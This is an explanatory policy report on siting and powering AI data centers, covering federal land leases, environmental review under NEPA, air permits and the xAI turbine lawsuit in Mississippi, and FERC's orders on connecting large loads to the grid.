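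Two of the biggest proposals are in Idaho. Rhea Data has applied to build a four-million-square-foot data center and a gas plant near Boise (Dawson, 2026, *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise*). The plan is at an early stage, and local officials oppose it (McCandless, *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use*). BLM is also considering a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls. *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled* (Pace, 2026) probably describes the same project. It reported preliminary talks about building on desert where a company had planned a large wind farm until the Trump administration blocked it.

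### How far each project has got

An application to BLM, a conditional selection and a signed lease are very different levels of commitment. The table gives the latest clear status of each project or group of sites.

| Site | Land | Planned power | Developer | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Former uranium plant and private land nearby | 10 gigawatts | SB Energy | Announced March 2026; DOE still working on the site lease in August |
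| Paducah, Kentucky | Part of a 3,550-acre site | 1.8 gigawatts | Brookfield | Announced July 2026; DOE still working on the site lease in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres offered | Not stated | Amentum | Chosen to negotiate a lease, July 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres offered | Not stated | Not stated | Initial proposals due November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres offered | None | None | DOE turned down all proposals for now |
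| Fort Bliss, Texas | 1,384 acres | Not stated | Carlyle | Conditionally selected March 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | 1,201 acres | Not stated | CyrusOne | Conditionally selected March 2026 |
| Five Air Force bases | More than 100 acres per site | At least 100 megawatts each | Not stated | Selection planned for January 2026 |
| Three Alaskan installations | About 4,700 acres | Not stated | Not stated | Proposals invited in 2026 |
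| Nine more Army bases | Varies | Varies | None yet | Proposals due January 2027 |
| Boulder City, Nevada | 80 acres | Not stated | Townsite Solar 2 | Approved June 2026; halted in September |

None of these projects clearly has both a signed site lease and a data center under construction. Some may have moved ahead without an announcement, since lease negotiations are mostly private. For example, Carlyle or CyrusOne could have signed leases since March.

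Biden's timetable called for data centers on federal land to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Of the projects in the table, only Fort Bliss has a published target that early, and that target is for initial operations.

### What a federal site leaves to solve

Federal ownership helps most with securing land. One agency controls a large area, so a developer does not have to buy out dozens of neighbors, any of whom could hold out for a higher price. County zoning often does not apply on federal land, although a private tenant's exemption is less certain than the government's. Some sites also have useful infrastructure on or near them. DOE says Paducah already has transmission capacity, water supply and fiber-optic connections, and Edwards has a large substation just outside its fence.

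Old nuclear sites are also contaminated. Cleanup at Paducah includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of polluted groundwater. DOE expects it to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, 34 years after the data center is due to be finished. Construction can start before the cleanup ends, because DOE can lease out the cleaner parts first. But builders will need to test the soil before they dig, and someone has to accept liability for any unexpected contamination they find. Brookfield and its lenders will probably want the government to keep that risk.

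Water can be a problem at any dry western site, whoever owns it. A Goshute tribe near Dugway opposes the data center proposed there because it fears the project would deplete groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The rule on neutral water use in the Army's latest offer may partly address such concerns. Developers can cool computers with very little water, but doing so usually takes more electricity.

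Electricity remains the main obstacle. DOE and the Air Force both make developers responsible for their own agreements with utilities. A developer on federal land therefore faces the same waits for a grid connection or turbines as one on private land, and still needs an air permit for a gas plant. In states like Kentucky, regulators must also approve the power contract.

If a developer builds its own power source on an Air Force base, the base gets the first right to that power during a grid outage. An AI company renting the data center would want to know whether its computers might lose power then, and the developer might have to build extra generation to reassure it.

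Building on federal land can add a legal step, because a federal lease triggers NEPA, which the same project may avoid on private land.

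## Can environmental review be skipped or shortened?

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. Most data centers on private land never undergo this review, because no federal agency has to approve or pay for them. When the law requires a review, agencies can often finish it in a year or less, and the Interior Department says it can do some in weeks.

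Federal laws on air, water and wildlife apply whether or not NEPA does. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is now in court because it ran dozens of gas turbines for a data center without air permits.

### When NEPA applies

A federal agency generally has to consider NEPA when it leases land to a developer, pays for a large part of a project or issues certain permits. A company that buys private land, borrows from a bank and takes power from the local utility may not need federal land, funding or any of those permits. Even power plants and transmission lines mostly need state rather than federal approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

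A data center's energy supply is more likely to need a federal decision than the data center itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license new reactors, and FERC must approve interstate gas pipelines. For example, a 4.5-gigawatt gas plant planned at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to supply data centers needs FERC's approval for its connecting pipeline. These decisions trigger a review of the reactor or pipeline even if the data center needs none. Air permits don't trigger a review, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974.

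Federal money triggers a review only in some cases. In 2023 Congress excluded loans and grants from review if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses them. Executive Order 14318, Trump's July 2025 order on data centers, went further. It requires agencies to presume that they lack substantial control if they pay less than half of a project's cost, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The Defense Production Act money for Alaska's new transmission line covers about 36% of the project's cost, so that money alone would probably not trigger a review. But courts apply the statute, not the president's presumption, so a judge could still find that an agency had substantial control if it paid 40% of the cost and dictated the design.

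### The three levels of review

An agency chooses the level of review according to how serious it expects the effects to be. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that the agency has found don't normally have significant effects, so officials only check that the project fits the exclusion and that there are no unusual circumstances. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives in detail, and take public comments.

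The typical times below come from a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office and, for impact statements, a 2020 study by the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

| Level of review | Typical time in the past | Deadline since 2023 | Deadline if the developer pays a fee | Interior's emergency target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 1 or 2 days at DOE; about 6 months at the Forest Service | None | None | None |
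| Environmental assessment | 13 months at DOE; 18 months at the Forest Service | 1 year | 180 days | About 14 days |
| Environmental impact statement | 4.5 years on average | 2 years | 1 year | About 28 days |

Few projects need an environmental impact statement, the longest form of review. The Government Accountability Office reported an estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were impact statements. But a large campus with its own gas plant could easily need an impact statement.

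Congress added deadlines for environmental reviews to NEPA in 2023. An agency can extend them after consulting the developer, and if it misses one, the developer can ask a court to set a new date. The July 2025 budget law also lets developers pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to get a faster deadline, a fee an AI company could easily afford. At Fort Bliss, the Army left at most 18 months between choosing a developer and starting operations. A one-year assessment would use up most of that time, while a paid six-month assessment would leave up to a year for construction.

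### Categorical exclusions for data centers

The quickest way through NEPA is to fit a project into a categorical exclusion. Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, gave agencies ten days to report which of their existing exclusions could help data centers and related infrastructure. It also told the Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new exclusions, which agencies may justify on "any sufficient basis." A 2023 change to NEPA also lets an agency adopt another agency's exclusion.

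The order did not itself exclude any project. To create a new exclusion, an agency has to show that the actions it covers normally have no significant effect on the environment. The agency must still check individual projects for unusual circumstances, such as a protected species on the site. An exclusion for fiber-optic cables or a small substation would be easy to defend, but one for a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant would be much harder.

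Skipping a review risks delaying a project. An appeals board halted the data center near Boulder City, Nevada, less than three months after its approval. A full assessment under the one-year deadline might have been quicker overall.

### Emergency reviews at the Interior Department

In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28 for projects covered by Trump's energy emergency. The next month it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

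NEPA has no general exception for emergencies. The Interior Department relies on its own regulations, which let officials make "alternative arrangements" when they have to act before they could finish a normal review. Such arrangements are clearly justified after a wildfire or flood, but less clearly for a mine that will operate for years, because opponents can argue that officials had time for an ordinary study.

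Interior's emergency procedures cover critical minerals and the energy sources named in Trump's emergency order, but not data centers. Interior could therefore use them for a geothermal plant that supplied a data center campus, but not for the campus itself. The procedures also apply only to Interior's own decisions. The Army and DOE, which control the largest sites on offer, have their own emergency rules.

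### The FAST-41 permitting program

FAST-41, named after Title 41 of a 2015 transportation law, coordinates federal permits for large projects without waiving any of them. A developer applies to the federal Permitting Council, and the agencies involved agree on a single timetable. They post it publicly online and must explain any delays. Opponents generally have two years to sue over a federal approval instead of six.

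Congress made AI and data storage projects eligible for FAST-41, the federal program for coordinating permit reviews, in 2022, three years before Trump's order. Projects usually have to cost more than $200 million and need a NEPA review. Many private campuses don't need one, so the program can't speed them up. The Compute Law Blog says the program can cut review time by roughly 18 months, citing the Permitting Council's list of its own accomplishments. The council has an interest in reporting a large reduction, and well-organized developers, whose reviews might have gone faster anyway, may be more likely to apply. Still, agreeing on a timetable early carries much less legal risk than skipping an environmental study.

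### Seven County and the harder path for lawsuits

Agencies often wrote very long reviews because they feared losing in court. The Supreme Court tried to reduce that fear in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal Surface Transportation Board had prepared a 3,600-page impact statement before approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal appeals court canceled the approval, partly because the board had not sufficiently studied the effects of more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast.

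All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion for five of them makes NEPA lawsuits harder to win in several ways:

- Judges must give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.
- Agencies do not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.
- A flaw in a review is not enough by itself to cancel an approval. There must be reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project if it had done the study properly.

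Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on narrower grounds. They thought the board had no power to reject the railway over what others might do with the oil, so it did not need to study those uses.

For a data center on federal land, the ruling probably lets the agency leave drilling at distant gas fields, or a power station that another company builds elsewhere, out of its environmental review. It probably can't leave out a gas plant on the same site, because that plant is part of the project. The ruling also does little to help an agency that has prepared no study, because a judge would have nothing to defer to.

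### Air, water and wildlife permits

A campus that avoids NEPA review still needs other federal permits. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a company must get a permit before it builds a significant new source of air pollution. Large sources also need an operating permit, which lasts up to five years.

Backup generators are rarely difficult to permit. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 and listed 184 New Source Review permits for them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most covered diesel engines that run only during outages. Gas turbines that supply a campus all year produce far more pollution, and state regulators may require expensive controls before approving them.

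The Clean Air Act has a narrow emergency clause. A governor can ask the president to declare a regional or national energy emergency. If the president does, the governor can suspend parts of the state's air plan for a particular plant for up to four months. The governor must find that this would relieve high unemployment or a loss of energy supplies for homes. Few AI campuses would qualify, and four months is a short time for a power plant meant to run for years.

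Builders generally need a permit under the Clean Water Act to put soil or rock into protected wetlands or streams. A 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Sackett v. EPA*, reduced the number of wetlands that the act protects. The Army Corps of Engineers issues two kinds of permit. An individual permit can take many months and requires a NEPA review. A nationwide permit approves a class of small projects in advance, so the developer often waits only about 45 days after notifying the Corps.

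Trump's order asked the Corps to consider a nationwide permit specifically for data centers and related projects, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. The Corps has since added data centers to its existing permit for commercial developments, which allows the loss of up to half an acre of wetlands. That is very little for a 1,000-acre campus, but developers can often redraw a site plan to avoid most of the wetlands. Other nationwide permits cover most places where power lines and gas pipelines cross water.

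Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult wildlife officials if a project it approves may affect a protected species. A formal consultation normally takes up to 135 days. In an emergency, the agency can act first and complete the consultation later. A project on private land with no federal involvement requires no consultation, but killing or harming a protected animal without a permit is still illegal.

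Under the Endangered Species Act, a committee of senior officials can exempt a federal action from the duty to avoid endangering a species, and it must do so if the defense secretary finds that national security requires it. The secretary could therefore secure an exemption for an AI campus on a military base, but the campus would still need its air and water permits.

### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

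xAI's data centers in the Memphis area show what can happen when a company starts generating power before it has a permit. At its first site, Colossus, it ran gas turbines without air permits until the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. For its next data center, Colossus 2, it put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

That same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

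The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines, which can generate at least 495 megawatts. Private groups can bring such a case because a state's air plan becomes enforceable under federal law once the Environmental Protection Agency approves it. The suit alleges that the turbines' annual emissions could include more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that the alleged nitrogen oxide emissions had risen to over 5,000 tons by November.

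xAI denies that the turbines have caused violations of air standards. It points out that regulators have formally found the Southaven and Memphis area to meet federal limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It also says the turbines really are temporary. A state order sets a retirement date for each one, nearly a dozen have already gone, and Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines in March 2026. These arguments appear in a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

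Mounting turbines on trailers is a weak basis for the exemption. DeSoto County News quoted a federal definition under which a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function." A turbine on a parked trailer seems to fit that description. According to Earthjustice, EPA had ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

The federal government nevertheless sided with xAI. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit over the data center's gas turbines, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin joined the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). In its filings, the government says that the military relies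 on xAI's Grok model and used it to help strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines but could not end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later the Justice Department tried again, asking her to declare that a private suit cannot continue over the government's objection and arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)).

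On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She rejected xAI's argument that private enforcement suits are unconstitutional, which makes the government's similar claim look weak. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In May the NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines while the case continues.

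The injunction is a bigger threat to xAI than the fines. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost xAI up to about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted all 27 turbines separately. xAI says that losing the turbines would effectively shut down Grok and cost the company billions of dollars.

xAI did gain many months of electricity that it might otherwise have had to wait for. Other developers may conclude that the gamble is worth it, particularly if the permanent turbines are running before a judge can order the temporary ones to stop. But the state's written approval did not protect xAI from being sued, and neither did the support of the Justice Department, the Pentagon and EPA. A company with less money, or without a military customer, would be taking a greater risk.

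### How often review causes the delay

NEPA is probably not the main cause of delay for most AI data centers. Many never need a federal review, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that access to reliable electricity may be the main physical constraint on expansion. If a campus is waiting for a transmission line, a faster review of the site does not help, but the review of the line can matter a great deal, especially where the route crosses federal land.

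Delays in environmental review often have causes other than NEPA. John Ruple and colleagues at the University of Utah studied about 41,000 Forest Service decisions made between 2004 and 2020. They found that a less rigorous level of review often did not lead to a faster decision. Common causes of delay included too few staff, unstable budgets, late information from applicants and the requirements of other laws. If the same is true of data centers, hiring more reviewers might save more time than creating new exclusions.

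Delays from lawsuits are a better argument for reform. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined appeals court decisions in NEPA cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency finished its review. If lenders will not finance construction while a case is pending, a lawsuit can delay a project by years even when the agency wins. The study covered only cases that reached an appeals court, so the average for all NEPA lawsuits is probably shorter.

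Supporters of environmental review argue that it catches problems while they are still cheap to fix, since moving a cooling system or a row of turbines after construction can cost millions. Public comments can also tell officials about a shallow well or a nearby school that the developer overlooked. A careful study gives a judge something to defer to, which has become more valuable since *Seven County*. These benefits are real but hard to measure, because nobody records the lawsuits and accidents that a review prevented.

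### Permitting bills in Congress

The most important recent bill on NEPA is the SPEED Act, H.R. 4776, which the House passed 221 to 196 in December 2025. It would narrow the effects that agencies must study, give opponents only 150 days to sue and make it harder for courts to cancel approvals. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Days after the House vote, two leading Senate Democrats suspended talks on permitting because the Trump administration had halted five offshore wind projects.

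Among other bills, the PERMIT Act (H.R. 3898) would loosen parts of the Clean Water Act, and the ePermit Act (H.R. 4503) would move more of the federal permitting process online. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 5927 would amend the Defense Production Act to speed up power plants, transmission lines and fuel supplies for "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure".

The SPEED Act would most help developers on federal land and the companies that build their pipelines. It would not have helped xAI in Southaven, where the dispute is about an air permit and NEPA never applied.

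## Can the government order the grid to connect a data center?

Outside an emergency, no federal agency can simply order a utility to connect a particular data center. But FERC, the federal electricity regulator, can change how grid operators study large customers, what services they offer and how they charge for new lines. FERC has pushed for such changes since December 2025. These changes could take months off the studies, and perhaps years off the wait for a developer who accepts occasional power cuts.

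### Why a new customer can need new lines

Electricity spreads over every available path, so a 500-megawatt campus can overload a line two counties away. To find such problems, engineers repeat their simulations with important lines or power plants out of service. If another large customer nearby withdraws its request to connect, the results may no longer hold, and the engineers have to redo some of the work.

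In PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid region, developers apply to the local utility, which studies the request by its own methods. PJM then checks that the utility's plan would not harm the wider network. PJM's tariff, which sets out its FERC-approved prices and terms of service, has no study rules written for large loads, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Yet PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers will account for 30 of those gigawatts.

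Customers above 200 megawatts typically wait at least five years between applying to connect and starting operations, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. FERC thinks the interconnection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days of that time.

### Who pays for the upgrades

When a utility in PJM upgrades its local network for a new customer, it normally adds the cost to its zone's transmission rates, which everyone in the zone pays according to their demand at the yearly peak. For major regional lines, PJM spreads half the cost across its whole territory and charges the other half to the areas that, by its calculations, use the line.

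Suppose a zone's grid costs $1 billion a year and its peak demand is 9,500 megawatts. A 500-megawatt campus then asks to connect.

| Case | Yearly grid cost | Peak demand | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $1,000 million | 9,500 megawatts | $105,000 |
| Upgrades cost $20 million a year and the campus opens | $1,020 million | 10,000 megawatts | $102,000 |
| Upgrades cost $20 million a year and the campus never opens | $1,020 million | 9,500 megawatts | $107,000 |
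| Upgrades cost $100 million a year and the campus opens | $1,100 million | 10,000 megawatts | $110,000 |

A campus that needs only modest upgrades lowers everyone else's rates because it helps pay for the existing grid. Other customers pay more if the campus never opens or if its upgrades cost too much, which in this example means more than about $53 million a year.

Upgrades can be expensive. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of demand growth in Dominion's Virginia zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 million per megawatt. Buckeye fears that its members will pay part of the $12 billion.

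### Where federal authority ends

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states, and a data center can fall under both. It buys electricity at retail under state rules, but it may connect directly to a high-voltage interstate line under federal rules.

The Act bars FERC from ordering a company to transmit electricity directly to a final consumer. FERC's rules therefore mostly apply to the utility that buys transmission service on a data center's behalf. They apply to the data center itself only where state law or the utility lets it buy that service separately.

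FERC bases its authority over the studies on its power to regulate transmission rates. A study determines which upgrades a utility builds, and the cost of those upgrades goes into the rates. FERC therefore concludes that the study process directly affects rates and falls under its exclusive authority. This argument is fairly strong, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that FERC can regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates. But the argument covers only the study, the service and the rates, and FERC said it did not need to settle its authority over everything else involved in connecting a customer.

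### The energy secretary's directive

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a national rule on connecting large loads. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. In January 2018, FERC unanimously rejected a section 403 proposal to support coal and nuclear plants, although Trump had appointed most of its commissioners.

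Wright's proposal, filed as docket RM26-4, covered customers above 20 megawatts. FERC asked for public comments on its main principles, which included these:

- Customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short should get faster studies, possibly within 60 days.
- Large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, perhaps with credits that return the money over time.
- FERC should examine the effect on reliability when an existing power plant partly leaves the grid to serve a new customer next door.

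DOE admitted that FERC had historically avoided regulating how customers connect, according to the law firm White & Case. DOE still argued that connecting a data center directly to the interstate network was part of transmission service and needed minimum federal terms. FERC later chose a narrower argument, based on the study and the rates.

The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026, FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) promised a decision by the end of June that would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable."

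### Data centers beside power plants

FERC had already started on a narrower problem in PJM. Some developers wanted to build data centers next to power plants and connect them on the plant's side of its link to the grid, an arrangement known as co-location. A data center could then take most of its power directly from the plant. PJM had no clear rules on how much such a customer should pay for the grid or whether it could promise to use less of it.

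On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that this gap made PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable. The vote was 5 to 0, which Akerman's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load* calls an increasingly rare outcome. FERC told PJM to offer three new services alongside its ordinary one:

- Interim service lets a customer use the grid when there is room until the upgrades for full service are finished.
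- Firm contract demand guarantees a fixed amount of power, and PJM has no duty to supply more.
- Non-firm contract demand provides power only when the grid has capacity to spare.

The order also narrowed what PJM has to study. If a 1,000-megawatt plant will send 900 megawatts to a data center next door, PJM need only study the 100 megawatts that will go to the grid, according to Mondaq's *FERC directs revisions to enable co-located load*. But an existing plant can't withdraw its power from the grid until upgrades to keep the region reliable are in service, and its owner must pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A deal with an existing nuclear plant may therefore take longer than expected.

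In June 2026 FERC largely upheld the order. By then PJM had proposed to start the three services on June 1, 2029, because it needed time to change its markets and software. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC urged PJM to reconsider and told it to explain whether any could start sooner. Starting the services three and a half years after the order would cancel much of their benefit for projects now in development.

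### The orders to six grid operators

On June 18, 2026, FERC responded to Wright with separate orders to six regional grid operators: PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and the operators for California, New York and New England. Each had 60 days to defend its existing tariff or propose changes, and 30 days to report on how it would find enough generation. FERC listed five areas of reform:

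1. Clear applications and fast studies for large loads.
2. Public information on the cost of upgrades, and agreements that stop those costs from falling on other customers.
3. Rules for data centers beside power plants, which PJM was already handling in its own case.
4. New services for customers willing to limit their use of the grid.
5. A process for studying power plants that serve a large load nearby.

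In its order to PJM, FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts rather than Wright's 20. It asked PJM to consider application fees, financial commitments that grow as a project advances, and a duty to disclose duplicate requests. It also wants utilities to check whether quicker technologies could avoid the need for a new line. For example, live monitoring of line conditions can often add capacity within one to three years.

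Fees alone will probably deter only the least serious applicants. SPP charges a non-refundable $10,000 and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study, which are small sums for a developer planning to spend billions. Agreements on the cost of upgrades should deter more of them. FERC's preliminary view is that the utility or other transmission customer should guarantee a minimum payment, even if the data center never opens, and post security for it. A campus that failed to open would then raise other customers' rates less than in the example above.

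The orders did not directly connect anyone to the grid, and FERC told operators to avoid disrupting existing agreements. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### Why FERC chose orders over a national rule

FERC chose separate orders over a national rule partly for speed. American Action Forum estimates that a rule would have taken two to five years. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said separate orders would be quicker but left open the possibility of a later national rule.

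The orders to the six grid operators also have a legal advantage over a nationwide rule. Section 206 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC replace rates and practices that it finds unjust and unreasonable, and the operators already run their networks under tariffs that FERC approves. A nationwide rule would have invited states to argue that FERC was taking over retail service. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) similarly concludes that the narrower orders are better able to survive state challenges.

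The orders have their own legal weakness. Under section 206, FERC must show that each operator's existing tariff is unjust, and White & Case questions whether comments gathered for a national rule provide enough evidence about any one region. The law firm Linklaters points out that the orders also do not apply to Texas or to utilities outside the six regions, including most utilities in the Southeast.

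### The dispute over cost and jurisdiction

Developers mostly want deadlines and predictable rules. Oracle told FERC that getting enough energy was among its most significant and widespread causes of delay. Amazon, Microsoft and many other companies argued that clear study rules or firmer financial commitments would deter speculative requests. Large technology companies have an interest in arguing this because they can afford deposits that might drive out smaller rivals.

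State regulators fear losing control to FERC. In April 2026, their national association told the commission that federal rules would make it harder for states to adapt to local problems and keep service affordable for other customers. States have also begun to adopt their own protections for ratepayers. From January 2027, large customers in Virginia must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60% of the generation, whether or not they use it.

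State rates only partly protect customers from the cost of new power lines. The Kansas commission told FERC that the minimum payments it requires protect customers from the cost of lines built in Kansas, but not from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers in other states if those data centers are never built. Only FERC can change how a regional operator divides those costs.

Consumer advocates from five states say the June order to PJM still doesn't address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC said it did not intend to change how PJM divides the cost of regional lines, so an expensive upgrade could still raise other customers' bills even if the data center opens on time.

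Utilities are divided. Those that own transmission lines can profit from building more of them, and several, including ComEd in Illinois and AES Ohio, have voluntarily signed agreements in which data centers guarantee minimum payments. Cooperatives and municipal utilities, which often depend on other companies' lines, want FERC to require such guarantees. The utility group AEP raised the concern that electricity prices could rise for everyone if data centers connect faster than new power plants.

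### Interruptible service

A developer may be able to avoid most of the wait for upgrades by agreeing to use less power at the busiest times. Suppose a local grid can carry 2,000 megawatts, and its existing customers use more than 1,500 megawatts for only 40 hours a year. A 500-megawatt campus would overload the grid only during those hours. The campus can be ready in two years, but the upgrade for uninterrupted service will take five.

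| | Wait for the upgrade | Accept cuts for 40 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First power from the grid | end of year 5 | end of year 2 |
| Hours without grid power in years 3 to 5 | 26,280 | 120 |
| Electricity used in years 3 to 5 | none | about 13 million megawatt-hours |

The campus gains almost three years of operation in exchange for power cuts totaling less than 0.5% of the year. A company training a model could save its progress and pause during the cuts, but one using a model to answer customers' questions would need backup power or another site to take over the work.

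The arrangement works less well as more customers use it. If a second 500-megawatt campus accepted the same terms, the grid would be full whenever existing demand passed 1,000 megawatts, which could be thousands of hours a year. An early contract that caps the hours of interruption would be worth much more than a later one without a cap.

FERC has already approved a service of this kind for SPP. For up to seven years, customers take power when it is available while they arrange permanent supplies or wait for upgrades. In PJM, customers on the new services will need automatic equipment that keeps them within their limits. PJM wanted to end service after a customer's first failure to obey an instruction, but FERC told it to wait for a second. FERC also ordered financial penalties for unauthorized use, at twice the firm rate.

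### Bringing a power plant

A developer can also build new power generation, which reduces the load on the grid and addresses the objection that data centers use up other people's electricity. But an ordinary power plant needs its own connection study, and the queues for those studies are also long.

Grid operators are therefore creating faster ways for power plants to connect. In June 2026, FERC approved a PJM fast track for projects of at least 250 megawatts that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). PJM will consider up to ten projects a year for two years. Twenty projects of the minimum size would provide 5 gigawatts, a sixth of the demand growth that PJM expected from data centers by 2030. Large gas plants could raise that total considerably. PJM also has rules that let a new plant take over the grid rights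 of a retiring one (PJM, 2026).

MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, planned a separate fast track for plants that serve a data center on the same site and send no power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Engineers have less to study for these plants. A developer choosing gas would still have to wait for a turbine, and the data center would have to shut down if the plant failed and it had no other supply.

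### Studying the data center and the plant together

Engineers usually study customers and power plants separately, which can lead to unnecessary construction. Suppose someone plans a 500-megawatt plant two substations away from a 500-megawatt campus. A study of the campus alone shows power flowing in from far away and overloading one line, while a study of the plant alone shows power flowing out and overloading another. A joint study shows most of the power traveling the short distance between them, so perhaps neither line needs an upgrade.

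The power developer Eolian told FERC that a study of one of its projects in PJM left out demand the company considered reasonably certain. The study called for expensive upgrades, and Eolian canceled the project, which could have served nearby customers. This is Eolian's account of its own project, but the flaw is plausible, and data center developers and several utilities support joint studies.

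SPP already has a version, open to plants no more than two substations from the large load they serve. A joint study must still test what happens when the plant breaks down, because the campus might then draw its full 500 megawatts from the grid. If the operator agreed to shut the campus down whenever the plant failed, fewer upgrades would be needed.

### FERC's rejection of PJM's plan

PJM also faced a shortage of power plants, which better studies could not fix. In January 2026 its board decided to develop a policy called "connect and manage." Under it, new data centers could connect without bringing new generation, but PJM would cut their power first when supplies ran short. On the same day, the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House called for a special auction for new power plants. Data centers that had neither arranged their own supply nor agreed to have their power cut would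 pay for it.

FERC froze the auction on September 29 and rejected most of the plan for data centers on October 9, keeping only two small parts, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the proposed cuts intruded on state authority and appeared to discriminate against data centers that lacked matching new generation.

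Four months before the decision, FERC had told PJM to offer services for flexible customers. The difference seems to be that a customer could accept or refuse the cheaper or faster service FERC wants, while PJM's plan would have imposed power cuts on customers who did not bring their own supply. Deciding which retail customers lose power in a shortage is also much closer to the states' traditional role than deciding how to study a transmission line.

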